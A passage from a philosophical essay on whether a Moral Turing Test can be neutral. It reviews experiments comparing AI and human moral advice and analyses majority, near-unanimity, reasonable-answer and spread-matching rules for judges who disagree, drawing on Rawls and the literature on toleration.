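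In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's replies with those of a professional adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The replies addressed 20 readers' dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's *New York Times* column. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example to reduce differences in style. The judges in their first study were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy, none of whom knew who had written which reply.

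When judges rated single replies for usefulness, Appiah and GPT-4 scored about the same. When they had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's reply 57% of the time. Online participants chose it in 59.6% of cases, experts in 55.5% and students in 51.3%, but only the online participants' figure was reliably above half. Only 11 experts made these choices, so the experiment could easily have missed a real preference among them in either direction.

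This study deals with length and polish better than most, though one sample reply cannot remove every difference. Terwiesch says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery. The same article describes a larger comparison by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. That comparison used 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in how nuanced the two seemed, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, a problem they avoided in their own study by using columns published after GPT-4's release.

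The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to treating such ratings as a measure of quality. Appiah may have thought for a long time about an answer that a hurried reader finds hard to accept, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of many such readers over Appiah. A defender of the Moral Turing Test can reply that Appiah may be wrong too, and that the expert panel did not clearly prefer him either. But an average hides how raters disagreed. If half found Appiah too strict and half too lenient, he could get the same middling score as a columnist whom everyone found dull.

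Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped to create MedEthEx, relied on professional ethicists alone. In their Ethical Turing Test, a program and an ethicist choose the right action in the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. In 2014 they reported giving 28 multiple-choice dilemmas to five ethicists and a later program, GenEth. The ethicists' choices matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One of the five, who worked on the project, agreed with the program every time, and the other four agreed about 85% of the time.

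Style can't explain this result, because the ethicists chose from fixed options and did not read anything the program wrote. The Andersons also counted each ethicist's answers separately, so their disagreement is visible. But the scoring counts every mismatch against the program, even when the ethicists disagree with each other. No program could match all of them on such a question, which is the problem Schuster and Kilov found in the training of MedEthEx.

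### Knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote it

In Garcia's experiments, judges agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not a machine had actually written them. This held on average for non-moral, impersonal and personal scenarios. So in personal dilemmas, judges could prefer the machine's answers and still tend to attribute the answers they liked to humans.

The judges decided for themselves which answers came from a machine, so this result doesn't show that they were prejudiced against machines. Someone who dislikes a cold justification for killing a patient may conclude that a machine must have written it, in which case the disagreement caused the belief. To find out whether the belief causes disagreement, researchers have to control what the judges are told about who wrote each answer.

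In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. The second group read a reply from each, with the sources named, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third group read the same replies without the sources named and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

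The researchers admit that the rise from 27% to 47% may partly reflect the change in the question, because wanting an adviser is different from finding a particular reply useful. The smaller gap between the second and third groups is better evidence of bias, because both groups answered the same question about the same replies. The AI did about seven percentage points worse when the source was named.

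A difference of seven percentage points can decide whether a machine passes a Moral Turing Test. Suppose 1,000 judges decide which agent is less moral, their votes split in the same way, and the machine fails if at least 527 vote against it. About 463 would vote against the machine if the agents were not named, so it would pass, but 532 would do so if they were named, so it would fail. This is a good reason to keep the descriptions anonymous, at least if the aim is to judge the answers alone.

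Distrust does not always stop people from following a machine's advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) presented participants with everyday choices between selfish and generous actions. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but advice changed their minds just as much when they thought it came from a language model. In a later study, a model's recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

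This is a reason to be wary of treating a panel's approval as a sign of good reasoning. If people hardly notice whether a recommendation comes with reasons, they may not notice much difference between good reasons and mediocre ones. Judges who compare two answers side by side probably read more carefully than people who want advice, but Landes and colleagues' result makes it risky to assume so.

### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

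Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, came closer to testing neutrality, although no machine wrote the advice. In the first of their four studies, 1,008 people in Britain read two dilemmas and said what they would do. The dilemmas might be whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar, and whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person. Participants then read advice attributed to either a human or an AI adviser, with the same reasons in both cases.

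Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice, and they blamed people more for following the AI's advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones in dilemmas like the one with the baby, where the death is a means of saving the others, but more in dilemmas like the one with the gas, where the death is a side effect. Their own views followed a similar pattern. About 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, while in the others, 42% favoured it and 46% opposed it.

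Myers and Everett had recorded these views beforehand, so they could check whether people simply trusted advisers who agreed with them. Agreement had the strongest influence on trust, but even after accounting for it, people trusted utilitarian advisers somewhat less in both kinds of dilemma. A utilitarian machine may therefore lose favour with judges who reject its advice and also gain less than it should from those who accept it.

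This is the best experimental evidence that judges' moral views affect how they rate an adviser. Style cannot easily explain the result, because the researchers wrote short justifications for both sides and kept them the same for humans and machines. But the judges rated trust, and in the comparative version of the Moral Turing Test they would have to say which adviser is less moral. The same people might answer that question differently, since someone might think it right to smother the baby and still be wary of a stranger who recommends it so readily.

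Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI to be utilitarian. Actual models do not fit this expectation very well. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 scenarios, and both models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the case. Overall, Garcia's models were no more utilitarian than people.

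The stereotype could still affect the imitation version. A judge who expects machines to decide by counting lives may take a human utilitarian for the machine, or mistake a machine that talks about duties for the human. A machine that shared the human's moral outlook would then do better or worse depending on what that outlook was.

### How much the judges disagreed

Kilov and colleagues are among the few who measured agreement between judges directly. For each pair of responses, they calculated the share of raters who chose the more popular one. This share averaged 72% in the first experiment and 73% in the second, which they describe as good consistency.

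These figures are less impressive than they sound, because even random votes produce a majority. If eight raters, the minimum the design called for per comparison, chose by coin toss, the larger side would hold about 64% of the votes on average. The raters agreed more than that, but not by a wide margin. The figures also do not show whether raters disagreed on principle or because they were tired.

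Meincke and colleagues' statistical model, which allows some participants to favour the AI's replies more than others, also indicates that the judges differed a good deal. Without source labels, a typical participant would choose the AI's reply to an average dilemma about 54% of the time. Someone one standard deviation more favourable to the AI would choose it about 70% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less favourable about 38%. The researchers did not investigate whether the judges' moral views explained these differences.

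### What a test of neutrality would need

Researchers could test neutrality by combining methods that these experiments used separately. They would first ask each judge for a verdict on the dilemma, as Myers and Everett did. This is more reliable than sorting judges into utilitarians and deontologists, because ordinary people's views don't fit neatly into either theory. A utilitarian philosopher would normally accept harming one person to save many and also think that everyone's welfare should count equally, including a stranger's and their own child's. Myers and Everett note that people who hold the first view are only slightly more likely than others to hold the second.

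The dilemma would have to be one on which moral theories disagree, such as the bridge case. Humans and machines would each write an answer in favour of pushing and an answer against, of equal length and in a similar style. Every judge would then compare one human answer with one machine answer, without knowing the source. Some results might look like these invented figures, which show how often judges prefer the machine's answer:

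| Judges' own view | Machine opposes pushing, human favours it | Machine favours pushing, human opposes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose pushing | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Favour pushing | 35% | 75% | 55% |

The separate figures show that judges mostly rewarded whichever answer shared their own verdict. If the test were neutral, the figures would be about the same in all four cells, apart from chance. The averages alone would show only that both groups slightly preferred the machine, which is close to what Meincke and colleagues found when they hid the sources.

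Researchers would also need roughly 390 judges in each of the two groups, each giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the groups. With a panel the size of Aharoni's, they could detect gaps as large as those in the table but would often miss smaller ones.

Finally, some of the judges should repeat the comparison a few weeks later. If those who oppose pushing reject the same answer again, their verdict probably reflects a settled view. If many change sides, some of the apparent moral disagreement is only inconsistency, and more careful judging might reduce it.

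## Whether tolerance of disagreement among judges makes the test neutral

Testers who worry that judges reward answers they agree with could adopt a tolerance rule, which would bar judges from failing a machine merely because they disagree with its moral view. A judge who opposes assisted dying, for example, could not fail a hospital robot simply for accepting it. Whether this rule makes the test neutral depends on what tolerance means and who decides its limits.

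### Two meanings of tolerance

A panel of judges in a Moral Turing Test can tolerate disagreement even if none of its members are tolerant. The judges can vote and produce a result without any of them thinking better of the views they voted against. Requiring each judge to pass a machine whose view she rejects is more demanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* divides this more demanding attitude into three components. The judge must object to the view, because otherwise she is indifferent to it or agrees with it. She must have a reason to accept it that outweighs her objection without removing it. She must also have a limit beyond which she rejects a view outright. A tolerant judge therefore sorts answers into those she agrees with, those she thinks wrong but tolerable, and those she thinks intolerable.

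The philosopher Rainer Forst calls toleration "normatively dependent", meaning that the reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting have to come from outside the idea of toleration. Telling judges to be tolerant may be good advice, but they still need some other standard to decide which answers to tolerate.

### Four tolerance rules

Suppose ten judges ask a machine three questions. The machine says that torturing a dog for fun is wrong, that a man may lie to an employer to save a friend's job, and that a doctor may help a terminally ill patient who asks to die. All ten judges agree with it about the dog, seven about the lie and five about assisted dying. A second machine gives the same answers, except that it says the doctor must refuse. The testers could deal with the judges' disagreement in at least four ways.

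Under a **majority rule**, a machine passes a question if more than half of the judges agree with it. Both machines pass on the dog and the lie, and both fail on assisted dying because each answer gets only five votes. Both would pass if the testers counted a tie as a pass. But if one supporter of assisted dying replaces an opponent, the machine that approves passes 6–4 and the one that refuses fails. If the public is evenly divided and the testers choose ten judges at random, the result depends mostly on luck, with a 25% chance of a tie and a 38% chance of a majority for each side.

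Under a **near-unanimity rule**, the testers count only questions on which at least nine of the ten judges give the same answer. Only the question about the dog counts, and both machines get it right. Which questions count also depends on luck, because if 90% of the public agree on an answer, a random panel of ten will reach the threshold only about 74% of the time. Two judges who enjoy dog fighting could also be enough to exclude the question about the dog. The testers could lower the threshold to seven, but then the question about the lie would count as well, and a machine that refused to lie for a friend would fail it.

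Under a **reasonable-answer rule**, each judge says whether a reasonable person could give the answer, even if she would not give it herself. The testers have to ask this directly because they cannot infer it from how many judges agree with the machine. Suppose all ten judges find the answers about the dog and the lie reasonable. The answer approving of assisted dying seems reasonable to the five judges who share that view and to three opponents, but the other two opponents consider assisted dying murder. Nine judges find the opposite answer reasonable, and one thinks that refusing is cruel to the dying.

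If a majority is enough, both machines pass every question. If the testers require nine votes, the machine that refuses passes and the one that approves fails because its opponents are less tolerant, even though the judges are evenly divided about assisted dying. A high threshold therefore favors whichever side is less tolerant of the other.

Under a **spread-matching rule**, the testers ask a machine the same question many times and compare how often it gives each answer with how often the judges do. To match the judges, the machine should always condemn torturing the dog, approve of the lie 70% of the time and approve of assisted dying half the time. Both machines always approve of the lie, so they are 30 percentage points away from the judges. One machine always approves of assisted dying and the other never does, so each is 50 points away. If the testers allow a gap of ten points, both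 machines fail on the lie and on assisted dying.

| Rule | Torturing a dog | Lying for a friend | Approves of assisted dying | Opposes assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Pass, 10–0 | Pass, 7–3 | Tie, 5–5 | Tie, 5–5 |
| Near-unanimity (nine of ten) | Pass | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reasonable answer (majority of judges) | Pass | Pass | Pass, 8–2 | Pass, 9–1 |
| Spread-matching | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

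Only the reasonable-answer rule requires an individual judge to pass a view she rejects. The other rules let judges disagree with one another, then settle the disagreement by majority vote, exclude it, or copy it.

If the judges are evenly split on assisted dying, a machine can match their disagreement perfectly by tossing a coin, but it would then help one patient to die and refuse the next for no reason. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a perfect match with a whole population can also hide large errors about groups within it. Suppose the judges are five nurses, four of whom approve of assisted dying, and five chaplains, one of whom approves. A machine that approves 20% of the time when answering as a nurse and 80% of the time when answering as a chaplain matches the panel as a whole, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

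A small panel of judges also gives an uncertain estimate of public opinion. If seven judges out of ten approve of the lie, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who approve runs from about 35% to 93%. Testers can narrow the interval by recruiting more judges. Models can also be brought closer to human opinion. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, report a method that improved alignment with human moral judgements by 64.3% and made the values that models express more diverse. But a closer match doesn't show that the human judgements were good.

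### Opposite conduct, the same score

Imagine the two machines work in a hospital where assisted dying is legal, and each controls a medicine cabinet. A patient with a valid prescription asks for the drug that will end her life. One machine releases it and the other refuses. Both may have passed with the same score under either the near-unanimity rule or the reasonable-answer rule, so the patient and the hospital can't tell from the result what either machine will do.

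A longer test leaves more room for machines to answer differently and still get the same score. Suppose nearly all the judges agree on 60 out of 100 questions and are divided on the other 40. A machine can get full marks on the 60 and answer the rest in any way without changing its score. If those 40 are yes-or-no questions, there are more than a trillion different ways to answer them.

A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing by describing both sides, but a machine in charge of a medicine cabinet has to either release the drug or not. Describing both sides is close to what Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism, in which a model covers the range of views that people support. Of the 29 works specific enough for their main classification, only four dealt with this kind of pluralism. The rest dealt with following a specified perspective or matching how common each answer is.

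A defender of the test can compare a pass to a hygiene certificate. A steakhouse and a vegetarian café can both earn one, and the certificate isn't meant to rank their food. Likewise, the test could exclude indecent machines and let buyers choose among the decent ones. This is a sensible use for the test, but not everyone will agree that the disputed questions are a matter of choice. A judge who thinks assisted dying is murder would say that a test for decency has to check a machine's position on it.

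### Where tolerance ends

If judges must tolerate every moral view, no machine can fail the test, not even one that recommends torturing dogs. But if judges may reject some views, someone has to decide which, and that decision is itself a moral judgement.

Leaving the decision to the panel doesn't make the test neutral. Suppose the testers had recruited ten white landowners in Charleston in 1850, all of whom found slavery acceptable. A man has escaped from a plantation, and one machine returns him to his owner while another hides him. The machine that hides him fails 10–0 under the majority rule. It also fails under the near-unanimity rule, which counts the question because the judges all agree. The judges probably think that only a fanatic would hide him, so the machine fails under the reasonable-answer rule too. Under the spread-matching rule, a machine should return the man every time.

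Testers today would refuse to use that panel, and they would have good moral reasons. They might say that the judges were wrong about slavery, or that enslaved people should have had seats on the panel.

Testers also have to decide which of the judges' objections deserve tolerance. Suppose a racist judge dislikes a robot nurse because it treats black and white patients alike, but passes it because the testers told him to be tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar "paradox of the tolerant racist", in which a racist who restrains his prejudice seems more tolerant the stronger that prejudice is. It concludes that he should give up the prejudice, and that an objection has to be minimally reasonable for restraining it to count as tolerance.

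Other judges will say that the testers have put the limit in the wrong place. Someone who believes abortion kills a child may see a machine that books an abortion much as an abolitionist would have seen the machine that returned the man to his owner. Someone who thinks pigs matter as much as dogs may point out that the whole panel has just condemned hurting a dog for pleasure, and that people eat bacon for pleasure. Neither will accept that reasonable people can differ on these questions.

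Senator Stephen Douglas, who debated Abraham Lincoln in 1858, wanted national politics to set aside the question of whether slavery was wrong and let the voters of each territory decide. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, asks how liberals who set moral controversies aside can oppose slavery without relying on a moral view of their own. Leaving a question open for the sake of peace makes sense only if neither answer permits something monstrous. Testers therefore seem to need at least a partial answer to the question of abortion before they can treat it as open.

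A limit on tolerance can be a moral judgement and still be right. According to the encyclopedia's entry on toleration, tolerance can be a virtue only if people can draw its limits in a justifiable, non-arbitrary way. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all limits are equally arbitrary, but justifying a limit doesn't make it neutral.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

Rawls gives the best-developed defence of such a limit. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) argues that free institutions normally lead people to hold conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, which he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists his explanations, which he called the burdens of judgment. They include complicated evidence, vague concepts, and differences in experience and in how people weigh the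 same considerations.

Judges can disagree about assisted dying for several reasons. It is hard to measure whether a change in the law puts pressure on disabled patients, or to say exactly when an illness is terminal. A nurse who has watched many painful deaths may see the question differently from a man whose doctors once wrongly gave him six months to live. If ten judges split evenly, they may all have thought carefully and honestly, so it would be odd for a test to treat five of them as morally incompetent.

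Rawls limits which views are acceptable by a criterion of reciprocity, under which people who propose terms for living together must believe that others, as their free equals, could reasonably agree to those terms. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons behind them. Rawls writes that Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept it. Slavery fails the criterion for the same reason, regardless of what ten landowners in Charleston think.

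People can also accept this limit without accepting the same moral theory. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, a Kantian because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. If testers based their limit on it, they could fail the machine that returns the man to slavery without first deciding between Kant and Mill, which was much of what Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted.

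This defence makes the limit far less arbitrary, but Rawls himself calls the political values behind it "intrinsically moral". Schuster and Kilov are also open about relying on moral values. They consider a disagreement reasonable only if the worldviews behind it are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as respect for individual rights. A judge who rejects those values will not find the resulting test neutral.

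The test's neutrality also depends on who counts as reasonable. If nearly everyone counts, racists can reject a rule against discrimination. If only people with good values and sound reasoning count, their agreement adds little, because the testers could have said themselves which answers they consider sound. Joseph Raz and David Enoch have raised a version of this dilemma against theories like Rawls's. Gerald Gaus takes a position in between, considering what people would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting points. His standard would let more answers pass than Rawls's, but it would also make it harder to say which ones fail.

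Testers also cannot prove that their standard is neutral by pointing out that all reasonable people accept it, if they define reasonable people as those who accept it. The encyclopedia's entry on public reason gives the example of a rule that moral principles are valid only if a man called Albert endorses them. Albert endorses this rule, so it passes its own test, but that gives nobody else a reason to obey him.

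Even if Rawls is right about politics, his theory does not carry over easily to judging a machine's morality. He applied public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and mainly to what court judges, officials and candidates say about them in public. Those matters do not include whether to lie to a friend's employer. He also asked which laws citizens should accept despite their disagreements. A voter can accept a law on assisted dying as legitimate and still think that a doctor who uses it acts wrongly. Rawls therefore gives that voter a reason to let the machine operate within the law, but not necessarily to say that it acted well.

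### The fair examiner

Philosophy examiners often give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject. This doesn't make them relativists, because they are marking how well the student argued. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to assess machines in much the same way, by whether their judgements are reasonable and consistent. On this view, a judge who opposes assisted dying can pass a machine that approves of it if the machine took seriously the risk of pressure on patients and explained why it thought safeguards could deal with that risk.

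An examiner who grades students on the quality of their arguments is probably the most natural model of a tolerant judge, and fair teachers show that it can work. But an examiner can't completely separate the quality of an argument from its moral content, because reasoning well about a promise includes giving it the right weight. If a student treats a promise to a dying friend as one small consideration among many, a Kantian examiner may think she has misunderstood what a promise is, while a utilitarian may admire her sense of proportion. Schuster and Kilov mention school grades among the decisions that can depend largely on who makes them.

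An examiner's tolerance is also selective. It resembles what the encyclopedia's entry on toleration calls the esteem conception, in which people think a view is mistaken but see some value in it and recognise that others hold it for good reasons. According to the entry, this conception sets narrow limits, because people can tolerate only views they respect. A judge may find nothing to respect in a machine's view that assisted dying is wrong because life belongs to God, even if millions of decent people share it.

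More importantly, an examiner can safely give a first-class mark to an essay that argues brilliantly for letting doctors kill patients without their consent, because nobody will die as a result. If a machine that controlled a hospital's medicines made the same argument, the danger to patients would matter much more than the argument's originality. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar addresses this problem by requiring answers to fall within a socially acceptable range as well as being well reasoned. That seems right, but the range again needs a moral limit.

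### Modesty about one's own view

Disagreement might also make judges less sure of themselves. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, neither should be confident of being right until they check. Philosophers call people who are equally well placed to judge a question epistemic peers. If the ten judges are peers, those who oppose assisted dying should admit they may be wrong, and hesitate to fail a machine that disagrees with them.

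The argument works best when the judges are evenly divided, and can count against tolerance when they are not. Suppose neither answer about the lie was more likely to be right before anyone voted, and each judge decides independently and is right 60% of the time. After a 7–3 vote, the majority has an 84% chance of being right. The three who condemned the lie should then think they are probably mistaken, which gives them a reason to side with the majority, and perhaps gives the panel a reason to fail a machine that agrees with the three.

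Even when a panel is evenly divided, its judges need not conclude that both answers are acceptable. A doctor would be reckless to give a patient a drug while thinking there was a 50% chance that doing so was murder. A judge who has lost confidence in her view may therefore still fail the machine that approves, because it took a grave moral risk. Another judge may say that refusing also carries a moral risk, since it may leave a patient in agony for no good reason. The judges can't settle which risk is worse just by being modest about their own views.

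Judges may also deny that they are peers. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many related questions too, such as when a human life begins to matter and what people owe to strangers. Each side thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable. This reply is a little too convenient, since it allows people to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough. But it is hard to refute, because there is no independent way to check which side is more reliable.

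### A limit that almost everyone shares

A defender could give up on complete neutrality and exclude only what nearly everyone condemns, such as slavery and torture for fun. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all accept this limit, and few people expect a moral test to be fair to the sadists it would exclude.

Gaus's *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* suggests that little would fall within such a limit. He argues that reasonable people agree only on matters that are few and abstract. They may all value liberty, for instance, and still disagree about whether it includes the right to insult a religion.

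The same thing can happen with cruelty. All ten judges condemned torturing a dog for fun, but they may not agree about an angler who hooks a fish, admires it and throws it back. One judge sees an animal suffering for someone's amusement, while another doubts that fish feel pain. The encyclopedia's entry on public reason describes such disagreements, where people accept that needless harm is wrong but dispute whether hate speech is harmful or whether certain creatures can be harmed. The testers must either use only examples so obvious that almost any machine would pass, or settle some of these disputes themselves.

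Whether a thin limit is neutral enough depends on what people want from the test. A company that sells robot companions could reasonably use a thin limit to reject machines that act as if they enjoy humiliating their owners. The limit would be neutral only among the theories that accept it, but few customers would object that other theories reject it. The same limit would not help a hospital choose between the two machines with medicine cabinets, since both would pass.

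### Tolerance without relativism

Judges do not have to be relativists to be tolerant. Tolerating a machine's view means accepting it despite thinking it mistaken, so a judge who thinks that assisted dying is right for those who approve of it and wrong for those who don't may have nothing to tolerate. Relativism doesn't always lead to tolerance either. If right and wrong depend on a society's standards, and those standards call for punishing heretics, then punishing heretics is right in that society. And since disagreement does not prove relativism, judges can recognise how much they disagree and still think that one side is right.

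Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who wrote on toleration in 1686, shows how someone can combine tolerance with firm convictions. Augustine had argued that Christians could use force to save people from religious error. Bayle replied that every sincere person, including an atheist, can learn certain moral truths about respect and reciprocity through reason, whereas religious beliefs rest on personal faith. People may be convinced that their faith is true, but being convinced doesn't entitle them to force others to follow it. Similarly, a judge could be certain that God forbids assisted dying and still think it unfair to fail a machine for not sharing her faith.

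According to the encyclopedia's entry on toleration, Confucian and Buddhist ethics have the same combination. Both teach that some ways of living are right for everyone and call for civility towards people who are mistaken about how to live. Buddhists may hope to persuade them.

Some critics of Rawls think his version of tolerance brings in a kind of doubt. They argue that if a judge accepts that careful, honest people reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, she should be less sure of her own. Defenders reply that she can believe a view is true without expecting others to live by it. A confident judge can probably follow a tolerance rule, but she needs a reason for her restraint, and respect for free and equal citizens would be a moral reason.

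### How neutral each rule is

The spread-matching rule comes closest to being both normatively and metaethically neutral. Once the testers have collected the answers, a utilitarian and a Kantian can calculate the difference between the machine's spread of answers and people's and get the same result, and so can a realist and a relativist. But the result only reflects how people answer. In Charleston in 1850, the rule would have favoured a machine that returned every runaway slave. The testers also have to decide whose answers to match. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate choice that any claim about pluralism has to state.

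The majority rule is not normatively neutral, because replacing one judge can reverse the verdict on assisted dying. People with different views about moral truth can agree on how the judges voted, but not on whether the vote shows that the machine was right.

The reasonable-answer rule is neutral between the normative theories that the testers regard as reasonable. Rawls's version excludes any theory that denies that citizens are free and equal. The rule is also partly neutral about metaethics, because Rawls claimed only that political principles are reasonable and left open whether they are true. A realist and an expressivist could both use it. LaCroix and Luccioni argue on metaethical grounds that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is, and a tester who claims only that an answer is reasonable avoids part of that objection. But an error theorist, who denies that there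 are any moral facts, will also deny that anyone is morally obliged to treat citizens as equals. For her, a pass shows only that an answer met the testers' standard.

The near-unanimity rule is neutral between theories that give the same answers to the questions it counts. People who hold those theories can accept the result without settling their other disagreements, although a realist will add that all ten judges could be wrong. If the judges are a fair sample of the people who will live with the machine, this may be the easiest rule to defend in public. But it gives little support to Bohn's claim that passing is enough for acting morally, because the machine only has to get the easy questions right. In the example, the utilitarian and the Kantian would learn that neither machine approves of torturing dogs, but not which one would release the drug.
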